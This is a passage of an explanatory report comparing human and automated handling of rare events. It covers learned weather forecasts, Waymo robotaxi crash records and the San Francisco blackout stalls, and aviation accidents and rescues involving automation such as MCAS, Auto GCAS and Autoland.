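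The October papers show that learned models can sometimes predict weather beyond local records. For heat and cold, good learned ensembles did at least as well as the physics-based one in most of the comparisons. These results don't contradict the experiment of Sun and colleagues, because a local record can resemble weather from elsewhere in a model's training data. In that experiment, FourCastNet had some success when its training data included strong storms from another ocean, but failed when the data included none from anywhere. Wessel and colleagues say that their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation. Testing for such limits would require retraining one of the new ensemble models without the strongest storms or heatwaves from any part of the world.

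Accurate forecasts also may not mean that a model has learned the underlying physics. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained machine-learning models to predict earlier weather from later weather. One model had useful accuracy 6.5 days into the past. This should be practically impossible, because running the equations of the atmosphere backwards makes tiny errors grow explosively. The researchers think the models succeed because their training data leave out the smallest and fastest movements of the air. The models learn how these movements usually affect large weather systems, without the errors that grow from them. That works well for familiar weather, but it may not work in conditions where these movements have different effects.

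Zhang and colleagues recommend running learned and physics-based models in parallel. Because learned models tend to make the same errors, a physics-based forecast is a better check on a learned one than a second learned forecast. A large disagreement between the two could also provide the warning that FourCastNet's output lacked. A forecaster would still have to decide which model to believe. Always choosing the physics-based one would not be safe, because in the heat of July 2022 it would have meant ruling out the temperature that London reached the next day.

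## Road records of driverless cars

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, has to act immediately, whereas a forecaster has time to overrule a weather model that fails to predict record weather. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, because other American operators publish few or no mileage figures. Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do, but they have blocked junctions during a blackout and driven over a lit firework. The American road safety regulator has also alleged that driverless cars in general get in the way of ambulances.

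### Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles

The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with nobody at the wheel.

Federal rules made operators of automated cars report almost any contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. People leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). To allow for this difference, Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police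 about each one, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the car. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 per cent and counted every "maybe" as a "yes", which favours human drivers in the comparison. That left 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars.

The human crash rate is the number of police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, divided by government estimates of the miles people drove there, about 222 billion. It excludes motorways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

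| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Waymo compared with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer (60 to 75% fewer) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% fewer (68 to 89% fewer) |
| Hitting the car in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% fewer (63 to 98% fewer) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% fewer (65% fewer to 3% more) |
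| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% more (62% fewer to 269% more) |

The human numbers are so large that nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's few crashes. If R is Waymo's rate divided by the human rate, and n is the number of Waymo crashes, the 95 per cent interval is roughly

R × e^(±1.96/√n)

The true ratio could differ from an estimate based on 64 crashes by a factor of about 1.28 in either direction. The cyclist estimate is based on only three crashes, so it could be off by a factor of 3.1 either way, and we can learn almost nothing from it.

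The Waymo car contributed little to many of these crashes. It was standing still in 28 of the 64, and the researchers thought it was, or might have been, the main contributor in only 10.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers ranged from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin its crash rate was 3 per cent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes. Waymo's miles were also distributed among the cities differently from those of human drivers, but this has little effect on the overall result, which is 67 per cent fewer crashes when the human rates are weighted by Waymo's mileage in each city.

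Other mismatches are harder to correct. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes occurred on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human ones. Waymo's cars may have done much more of their driving on slow streets, but nobody has published the mileage by speed limit. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside to hurt, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better.

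Deaths are still too rare for a comparison with human drivers. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the study, but by the 3/n rule this shows only that their rate was probably below 6 per 100 million miles, so it could have been higher or lower than the human rate of 2.2.

### Waymo's count of serious injuries

In its own comparison, which covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026, Waymo reports that its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The often-quoted figure of 94 per cent comes from Waymo's *From the road* (2026), which covered 220 million miles to the end of March.

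A 95 per cent reduction, or 55 fewer serious crashes, implies that Waymo had about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. With the usual uncertainty for rare events, a count of 3 is compatible with an expected number from 0.6 to 8.8. The true reduction could therefore be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent, before allowing for errors in the human figure.

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32 per cent of crashes with any injury go unreported, but makes no such correction for serious-injury crashes. On this basis, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Without the correction, the figure would be about 74 per cent.

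The weighting has a much larger effect in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate there at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise the first figure only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo's benchmark is weighted toward the dense streets where its customers want to go. Waymo's approach is reasonable, since those streets are more dangerous, but the size of the adjustment depends on a model. The IIHS estimate avoids that model, but it compares Waymo's city driving with quieter driving elsewhere.

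Both comparisons are with actual drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Still, the average driver is the right comparison for the first claim in the old argument, that people fail at ordinary work through lapses like these. The evidence for that claim is strong for Waymo's cars on city streets without much snow. It does not extend to other companies, and Teoh and colleagues warn that it may not hold in new places.

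### The night the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights, and its cars treat a junction without working lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the cars sometimes send a request for a person at the company to confirm that it is safe to go.

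Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. However, so many cars sent confirmation requests at once that the requests piled up. Cars waited at junctions with their hazard lights on, adding to existing traffic jams. Waymo had introduced the confirmation check as a precaution when its fleet was small, and it had worked in smaller outages. The company eventually suspended its service and instructed the cars to pull over.

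At a city hearing in March, officials discussed 63 reported cases of cars stopped in junctions, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. If those were the only failures, the cars got through more than 99 per cent of the dark junctions they reached. But Waymo counted the successes itself, and the 63 failures include only reported cases. Even a 1 per cent failure rate can seriously disrupt traffic when each failure blocks a junction.

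Nobody outside Waymo knows how many of its cars stalled when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark. Local News Matters put the number at more than 1,500, but Jacobs' *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* reported at the time that the company had just over 800 cars in the whole Bay Area. Waymo's representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", but called further details a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026), city supervisor Bilal Mahmood claimed that the cars had hindered emergency vehicles on their way to the burning substation.

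The cars did quite well at novelty detection. They recognised dark traffic lights and asked for help when they were unsure. Each dark light was a rare event covered by a rule, but the number of them was new, and the requests for help overwhelmed the people who were supposed to answer.

### Seventy people for a whole fleet

Waymo's remote staff advise the cars but do not drive them. When a car cannot determine how to proceed, it sends a request, staff advise on the safest action, and the car normally continues by itself, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In partial automation, by contrast, someone in the driver's seat must be ready to take the wheel.

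CBS News reported that about 70 such people were on duty at any time for the fleet. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), or about 36 for each person on duty.

Seventy people are plenty as long as the cars need help at different times. If each car needs help 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 25 cars will need it at any moment, and the number will almost never come near 70. Now suppose a blackout makes 200 cars request help at once, and each request takes two minutes. Even if all 70 people work only on these requests, the last car gets its answer after six minutes. By then the first cars have reached another dark junction and requested help again.

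The company could hire more people, but it would have to pay them to sit idle on normal days. They would also have to stay ready for emergencies that seldom came, the problem Bainbridge described. Cummings, who ranked tasks by uncertainty, told Cyprus Mail that the federal government should regulate remote operations and require backup for a catastrophic failure. California's motor vehicle department was already drafting standards for remote drivers.

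Extra staff would not help if the cars couldn't reach them. Waymo blamed the backlog, but CBS News reported that the mobile network had also failed and cut cars off from the company. Most of those cars pulled over and parked. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued at the time that the cars could have handled the situation without a connection, and that regulators had created the problem by requiring one. Human supervision can make a system less reliable if it has to wait for a person it can no longer contact.

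### When stopping is dangerous

A robotaxi usually stops when it meets a situation it can't handle. This is often sensible, because a stationary car has little energy to hurt anyone with and a person can sort out the problem later.

The harm a driverless car causes by stopping depends on where it stops. A car at the kerb delays only its passengers, while a car in the middle of a junction may hold up an ambulance. On a railway crossing or in rising floodwater, stopping could be the worst choice.

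A rule for stopping that is safe for each car can be unsafe for a fleet, because the disruption also depends on how many other cars have stopped. If one car blocks a lane, traffic can go round it, but a second car in the next lane closes the road. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis in the blackout were blocking other robotaxis. Freeing one might require moving another first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

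Pulling over is not always safe either. In San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. Moving out of traffic after a crash is normally good practice, but the car had not recognised that she was underneath it. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company later closed its robotaxi business.

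### Fireworks, school buses and floods

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, after a fireworks display drew large crowds. The bridge was closed and many people had lost phone signal. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that some cars ran out of power and needed towing. Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, said that a car without communications can't get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants can't free 100 cars at once.

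Waymo had already changed its software after the blackout to give its cars more information about power cuts, but this was little help in a traffic jam with the power on. The system still struggled when many cars needed help in the same place while the network was failing, because the change addressed only one of the causes of that problem.

That same evening, a Waymo car with passengers inside drove over a lit firework but didn't catch fire. Another Waymo car, which was empty, did catch fire. Nobody was hurt in either incident. The car with passengers should have stopped, which is the opposite of the problem in the blackout. Making cars more decisive reduces unnecessary stops but may also make them drive on when they should stop, a tradeoff similar to setting a baggage screener's threshold.

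Some failures have involved ordinary situations. Jacobs reported that in December 2025 Waymo issued a software recall because some of its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Every driver in the United States learns to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. A machine that drives well on average can therefore fail at something most people find easy, so it is too simple to assign routine work to machines and exceptions to people.

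Floods are a more difficult case. Several Waymo cars stalled in traffic when water rose as high as three feet in parts of San Francisco in November 2026, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Stopping short of deep water may be the best thing a car can do, even if it holds up the traffic behind. A human driver who pressed on might have kept traffic moving, or the car might have floated, so we can't tell from the number of stalled robotaxis alone whether they handled the flood better than human drivers would have.

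### A letter about edge cases

In a letter to developers of driverless cars on 8 July, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), the federal road safety regulator, described "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond properly to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA rejected the description of emergency scenes as edge cases, the industry's common term for unusual situations at or beyond the limits of what a system was designed for.

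Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". He called the failure to handle them a functional insufficiency and told developers to put their resources into fixing it.

Morrison's point is even stronger for a fleet than for a single driver. Waymo equates 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, or about 880,000 miles each. Its cars drove roughly 51 million miles from the end of March to the end of June 2026. At that rate, a once-in-a-lifetime event for a driver would happen to the fleet four or five times a week. Licklider made a similar argument about aircraft faults.

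NHTSA planned to meet developers by the end of July to hear their solutions. It had also begun developing national performance standards for automated vehicles and drafting its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, issued with the letter. The letter ordered no recall. Waymo's fleet kept growing, and by August the company was deploying cars in 15 American cities, where they continued to meet situations they were not prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). The stalls in the November flood came four months after the letter.

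The letter establishes that there is a problem worth fixing, but not how common it is. Morrison gave no number of incidents, no mileage and no comparison with human drivers.

### A blocked ambulance is not a crash

The good crash record and the regulator's complaint are compatible because they concern different harms. Teoh and colleagues counted crashes, and Waymo includes a crash in its comparison only if something touched its car. Neither count would change if a robotaxi held up an ambulance for four minutes and the patient died. Both would also leave out the close calls with pedestrians and cyclists that a CNN investigation found, according to *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026).

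The harm done by obstructions should be weighed against the crashes avoided. By Waymo's figures, its cars avoided about 55 serious-injury crashes over 271 million miles. If one obstruction in a hundred caused a death or serious injury, 5,500 obstructions over the same distance would cancel out that benefit; if one in ten did, 550 would. Known cases seem far fewer than either number, but nobody has published a full count of the obstructions or measured how much harm they did. The balance could also change in a single day if an earthquake left hundreds of cars blocking routes that fire engines needed.

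Human drivers obstruct emergency vehicles too, which is why the law provides for fines and even jail. They also block junctions when traffic lights fail, and police had to direct traffic at some junctions during the San Francisco blackout. But there is usually no record when a driver hesitates in front of a fire engine, while a stalled robotaxi is often filmed and carries its company's name. To compare the two fairly, researchers would need to know how often each meets an emergency vehicle and how often each delays it. Waymo could supply much of this information for both, because its cars' cameras also film the drivers around them.

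The claim that people handle exceptions better than driverless cars remains unproven on the road. It is plausible for emergency scenes, where a human driver can understand a police officer's shout or back out of a street when a firefighter waves. The incidents show that driverless cars sometimes fail badly in such scenes, but not how often they or human drivers do.

### One fault, one correction

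The blackout is a clear example of common-mode failure. Waymo's cars shared a rule, a phone network and a few dozen remote staff, so one event could disable many of them together. Human drivers also slowed down at dark traffic lights, but they did not have to wait for remote staff to tell them to go. A robotaxi fleet in the Chinese city of Wuhan has also come to a standstill. Even without a citywide emergency, a fault in shared software or a central computer can stop cars that are far apart.

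The average number of stoppages per mile doesn't show the risk of many cars stopping at once. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars has 1,000 stoppages a year. If they happen independently, about three cars stop each day and hardly anyone notices. If they all happen in the same hour, traffic may stop across the city, even though the rate per mile is the same.

The connection that can spread a fault through a fleet can also deliver the fix. After the blackout, Waymo sent every car an update with information about regional power cuts so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. The school bus recall was also a software update. A human driver who learns from a mistake around a fire hose can't pass the lesson to every other driver in the city overnight.

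Updating the whole fleet's software is an advantage for rare events, because every car can be corrected after only a few failures. But an update can't help the first time an unprecedented event occurs, and the correction that follows may be too narrow, as the Presidio jam suggests. An update can also introduce a new fault to every car at once. An operator can reduce that risk by sending the update to a few cars first, but a trial on ordinary days won't reveal how the new software behaves in a blackout.

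### Rehearsing a disaster

Developers would rather find these failures in simulation than on the street. The CriticalScenes experiment and the enriched testing of Feng and colleagues provide some evidence that this is possible, but only for dangers between a car and nearby vehicles.

To find the failure in the blackout, engineers would have had to simulate hundreds of cars, the staff answering their requests and a phone network under strain. A simulation of one car at one dark junction would have shown it behaving well, stopping and asking for confirmation. Koopman told Cyprus Mail that regulators should now require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake. A test of this could include the city's emergency staff, who struggled to reach Waymo during the blackout until the mayor phoned the company himself.

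Waymo's low crash rate can't show whether simulated training works, because the company has also changed its software, maps and service area while gaining experience on real roads. A better test would put cars with and without the simulated training through the same emergency scene on a closed track. An outside body would choose details that the developer hadn't seen. Real firefighters could time how long each car delayed them, and human drivers could take the same test.

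## Aviation accidents and rescues

Airliners carry recorders that store instrument readings, control movements and the voices in the cockpit, so investigators can often establish, second by second, what the crew and the automation each did. This makes accident reports some of the best evidence of how people and machines perform in an emergency. Some crews have saved aircraft in situations that no checklist covered, while others have crashed aircraft that would have kept flying if the crew had done almost nothing. Automation has caused some emergencies and rescued people from others. The reports can't show how often each of these happens, because investigators don't examine most emergencies that end well.

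### Geese over New York

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320 with 155 people aboard, hit a flock of Canada geese soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport. Both engines lost almost all their thrust at about 2,800 feet. Three and a half minutes later, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the aircraft on the Hudson River. Everyone survived, although five people were seriously injured.

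Bird strikes are a known hazard, and American records from 1990 to 2008 include 108 aircraft on which birds had damaged two engines. But the crew had never practised losing both engines so close to the ground. In the airline's simulator training, the engines failed at 25,000 feet and at least one always restarted. Airbus had written its checklist for a double engine failure above 20,000 feet, and the crew got through only about a third of it, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010).

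The engines' electronic controls could detect a problem but couldn't show the pilots that the damage was beyond repair. First officer Jeffrey Skiles therefore spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight engines that were still burning fuel. Meanwhile, Sullenberger started a small auxiliary engine that supplies electricity, a step too far down the checklist for the crew to have reached. This kept the flight-control computers in their normal mode, which mattered at the end of the flight.

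### With and without a delay

Could the aircraft have reached a runway? Investigators asked pilots to try it in an Airbus simulator, starting just before the engines failed.

| Runway | Usable attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro 19 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 15 | 8 |

All eight successful pilots were able to turn towards the airport immediately because the investigators had fully briefed them on what would happen. Sullenberger and Skiles had to work out what was wrong and decide what to do. The investigators allowed 35 seconds for this and ran one attempt with that delay, to the runway that had been easiest to reach, and it failed.

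One failure is weak evidence, because even if pilots could reach the runway 95 per cent of the time after such a delay, one attempt in twenty would fail. The aircraft's height is better evidence. A minute after the bird strike it was down to about 1,650 feet, and later in the glide it lost about 1,000 feet a minute. MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010), published on the day the NTSB finished its work, reported that tests showed Sullenberger could have made it back to LaGuardia, but this is true only if he had turned at once. Airbus, in a filing that MPR News quotes, called a return technically feasible but thought the pilots had made the right decision.

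An autopilot that turned for a runway the moment both engines failed would have avoided the delay, but in the trials, briefed pilots who did the same landed only about half the time. With 15 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 79 per cent. A direct return to LaGuardia also meant crossing Manhattan, where a failed glide could have killed people on the ground. A computer can work out which runways are within gliding distance much faster than a person can, but to choose well it would also have needed information that the engines would not restart, which no commercial engine of the time could provide.

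Landing on the river was also risky. The NTSB attributed the good outcome mostly to "a series of fortuitous circumstances", including calm water, good visibility and ferries close enough to pick people up. It still concluded that ditching gave the best chance of survival.

### What the flight controls contributed

A wing stalls if its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The A320's computers prevent this by limiting how far the pilot can raise the nose, whatever he does with the control stick.

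Sullenberger believed he was keeping to a safe speed, but in the last 200 feet he was flying 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that gave a proper margin above a stall. The NTSB attributed this partly to stress and workload. The aircraft had a spoken low-speed warning, but alerts about the approaching ground took priority and probably suppressed it. In the last 50 feet he pulled the stick all the way back, and the computers prevented a stall.

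The computers also weakened the pilot's nose-up command. The aircraft touched down at an angle of attack of 13 to 14 degrees, below its limit of 17.5 degrees, so the computers held the nose lower than the wing required. It hit the water at 12.5 feet per second, more than three times the rate assumed in its certification, and the rear of the fuselage broke open. A pilot without the protection might have landed more gently or might have stalled just above the river. In simulated ditchings, 11 of 12 usable attempts also came down too steeply, even though those pilots expected the ditching and were in no danger.

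The captain chose the river and started the auxiliary engine before reaching that step in the checklist, which supports the idea that people can improvise well. But he also made the ordinary error of flying too slowly, and the computers guarded against the consequences.

### Fifty minutes of fault messages

On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people aboard, burst a few minutes after takeoff from Singapore. Fragments tore through the wing and cut wiring, fuel lines and hydraulic pipes. Engines had burst before, but no procedure covered this combination of damage.

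The aircraft's monitoring system detected dozens of faults and displayed a procedure for each, but it could not determine how the faults were related or which of its instructions no longer made sense. The crew spent about 50 minutes going through the procedures. They refused to move fuel between tanks, as one procedure instructed, because they didn't trust the damaged pipes. Captain Richard de Crespigny later wrote that he eventually turned his attention from what had failed to what still worked.

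The landing-distance program returned no result at first. After the crew revised their inputs, it calculated that they could stop with about 100 metres of runway to spare. They stopped with about 150 metres left, and nobody was hurt.

It is hard to say how a less capable crew would have fared. The computers kept the aircraft controllable throughout, so an early crash was not inevitable. But a crew that obeyed every message might have pumped fuel into a leaking system, and one that hurried back might have run off the runway. A normal crew of two or three would also have had fewer people to deal with the same number of messages. Five pilots were in the cockpit that day because one captain was checking de Crespigny's performance and another was supervising the checker.

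### When the autopilot let go

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, had a much simpler problem. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that the readings disagreed, disconnected the autopilot and switched to a mode without protection against stalling. Their designers intended this, because the computers can't safely fly the aircraft using airspeed readings that may be wrong.

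The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, then fell for three and a half minutes with its nose raised, and all 228 people aboard died. The French investigators found that correct airspeed readings had returned within about a minute of the first fault. If the pilots had kept the nose angle and engine power roughly unchanged, the aircraft would almost certainly have kept flying.

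The automation made the crew's task harder. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose for a brief period, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. He may have taken this to mean that he was making things worse.

The event had precedents. The investigators examined 13 earlier cases in which similar airliners had lost reliable airspeed at cruising height, and all of those crews had kept control. But when Flight 447's autopilot disconnected, the two co-pilots had to take over, and they had never trained to fly by hand at that height with unreliable airspeed. Bainbridge had warned about this kind of handover. The captain had left for a rest about eight minutes before the trouble began. He came back a minute and a half after the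 autopilot disconnected and did not work out what was happening in time.

### When the automation causes the emergency

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising normally off Western Australia when its computers pushed the nose down twice. The first dive threw people against the ceiling, and at least 110 passengers and nine crew members were hurt.

The Australian investigators traced the dives to a gap in the logic of the A330's flight-control computers. A faulty unit was sending brief false readings of the angle of attack. If one reading suddenly differed from the others, the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. The designers had not foreseen that a second false reading might arrive just as the 1.2 seconds ran out. When that happened, the computers accepted the reading and acted as if the aircraft were about to stall.

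The captain immediately pulled back on his stick, but the aircraft did not respond at first. The crew did not learn the cause during the flight, so they diverted to the nearest suitable airport and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive. The aircraft had been flying normally and would not have dived without the protection. Three months later, a similar protection kept Flight 1549 from stalling over the Hudson. Airbus had designed the logic to tolerate errors, and the investigators knew of only this one failure in more than 28 million flight hours, so testing was very unlikely to have exposed it.

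Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to lower the nose when a sensor showed too high an angle of attack. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, a faulty sensor activated it soon after take-off. The captain countered it more than 20 times before passing control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft then dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

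By the time of the second crash, in March 2019, pilots had heard about MCAS. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 cut the power to the motor MCAS used, as Boeing advised. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the backup wheel by hand. They restored the power, MCAS lowered the nose again, and 157 people died. Both flights would probably have been normal if MCAS had not acted.

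Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and counter it within seconds. American investigators later found that Boeing had tested this in a simulator without the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. This was the same mistake as judging Flight 1549 by the performance of pilots who knew what was coming. Boeing eventually changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time it was triggered, and American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

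The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. With help from a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit, they cut power to the stabilizer trim motor and continued safely to Jakarta. Their written report didn't mention that they had cut the power, and the next crew took off without knowing.

### Six thousand aircraft in a weekend

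On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down in cruise without being commanded to. According to the preliminary facts in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from France's accident investigation bureau (BEA), this probably happened as control passed from one flight-control computer to another. The autopilot, which remained engaged throughout, corrected the movement after four or five seconds and stopped the descent. The crew then diverted to Tampa. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports 22 injuries.

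Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one type of flight-control computer running a particular version of its software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency says a software update introduced the weakness. The official investigation has been more cautious. A post on its progress in the blog Adam Report (2026) calls the software's design a "possible contributing factor".

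On 28 November, EASA ordered airlines to fix the affected aircraft before flying passengers in them again. Most could do so by restoring the previous software version. According to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*, about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and by the following Monday Airbus said fewer than 100 still needed the fix.

This was potentially a common-mode failure, since thousands of aircraft shared the fault. EASA warned in its order that a worse movement could overload an aircraft's structure, but the injuries on one flight were enough to get the rest of the fleet corrected within days. Waymo's school bus recall worked in much the same way. If everyone on the aircraft had been wearing a seat belt and nobody had been hurt, a five-second dip that the autopilot corrected might have received far less attention.

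### Machines that take over

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they become disoriented or lose consciousness in a hard turn. Since 2014, the US Air Force has fitted its F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When a crash is about to become unavoidable, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot.

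The developers' first priority for Auto GCAS was to do no harm, their second was not to get in the pilot's way, and their third was to avoid the ground. The system therefore waits until about a second and a half before the last moment when it could still pull up. Pilots who are in control almost always act earlier, so this timing keeps false alarms rare. It also makes it unusually clear that an aircraft with an unconscious pilot would have crashed without the system. In 2016 the Air Force released a video in which a student pilot passes out and his F-16 dives while his instructor shouts at him to recover, until the system pulls the aircraft up. The Air Force has credited Auto GCAS with saving at least ten pilots.

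Auto GCAS doesn't have to identify why an aircraft is diving, so it can deal with causes that nobody foresaw, as long as its map and sensors are accurate and the aircraft can still climb. The pilot does the routine flying and the system handles the emergency, which is an exception to the old formula of automating routine work and leaving emergencies to people.

Once active, Garmin's Autoland chooses an airport, announces by radio what the aircraft will do, flies there and lands. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can also start by itself if the pilot seems to be incapacitated. It first landed an aircraft in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, near Denver. The aircraft was a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air from 1984, and its owners had added Autoland that February, according to King Air Magazine.

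Garmin's Autoland system took over a King Air B200 and landed it after the cabin suddenly lost pressure, which can make people pass out at high altitude. *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025) reported that two pilots and no passengers were aboard. Both pilots had put on oxygen masks and chose to leave the system engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. The operator praised their "exceptional judgment" (Thurber, 2025, *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*). Early news coverage, however, had suggested that the system saved people who couldn't fly.

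The flight proves that Autoland can complete a landing outside a test, and the system would presumably have done the same if both pilots had passed out. But the two pilots were conscious and could probably have landed the aircraft themselves, so the flight doesn't prove that Autoland saved anyone's life. Autoland responded well but misidentified the situation, announcing by radio that the pilot was incapacitated.

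### Recoveries that nobody counts

Cases like these can't show how often crews succeed, because people chose them for how they ended. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engine fault occurs 10,000 times, and crews recover 9,990 times and crash 10 times. If investigators study every crash but only the ten most dramatic recoveries, the published reports will show a success rate of 50 per cent, when the real rate is 99.9 per cent.

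Pilots coped with failed airspeed readings in 13 of the 14 cases examined. Flight 447 was the exception, and considering it alone would suggest that pilots can't cope with this failure. The 13 earlier cases include only those for which the investigators had enough data.

Safety researchers have tried to estimate what the reports leave out. A working group of American regulators and industry experts reported in 2013 that pilots deal with a malfunction on about one normal flight in five. The figure came largely from trained observers who sat in the cockpit on ordinary airline flights.

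In 2019, Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA used this figure in a calculation that pilots' groups often quote. Airlines worldwide made about 244 million flights from 2007 to 2016 and had 388 accidents. If pilots managed a malfunction on 20 per cent of the flights, they did so about 49 million times. If human error played a part in 80 per cent of the accidents, it contributed to about 310. That makes roughly 157,000 managed malfunctions for every accident involving human error.

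Most malfunctions are minor, and many would have done no harm if the crew had ignored them, so pilots prevented fewer than 49 million crashes. If more than one malfunction in 157,000 would have ended in an accident without the crew, crews prevented more accidents by handling malfunctions than their errors contributed to. At one in 10,000, they would have prevented about 4,900 accidents, and at one in a million, only 49. Nobody knows the true share, and the calculation assumes that American observations apply to the whole world.

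Holbrook and colleagues interviewed pilots and air traffic controllers, arguing that researchers should study how crews keep ordinary flights safe as well as how they fail. Many of the examples involve anticipation, such as carrying extra fuel because a storm may close the destination. If it does, the flight diverts routinely and no emergency appears in the records.

Automation also has uncounted recoveries. Autopilots correct for gusts on every flight, and computers that limit the angle of attack may have prevented many stalls that no one thought worth reporting. A fair comparison of pilots and automation would need the number of dangerous situations each faced and how many each would have resolved without the other. Flight recorders could supply part of the first number, but the second requires judging what would have happened, which even the careful trials for Flight 1549 could settle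 only roughly.

### One pilot awake

Despite these gaps, European regulators had to decide whether to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. Airlines now carry a third or fourth pilot on long flights so that crew members can take turns resting. Between 2019 and 2022, Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA for approval of single-pilot cruising, according to The Independent's *Plans for planes to be flown with one pilot in cockpit*. EASA required it to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots, and commissioned a study led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre.

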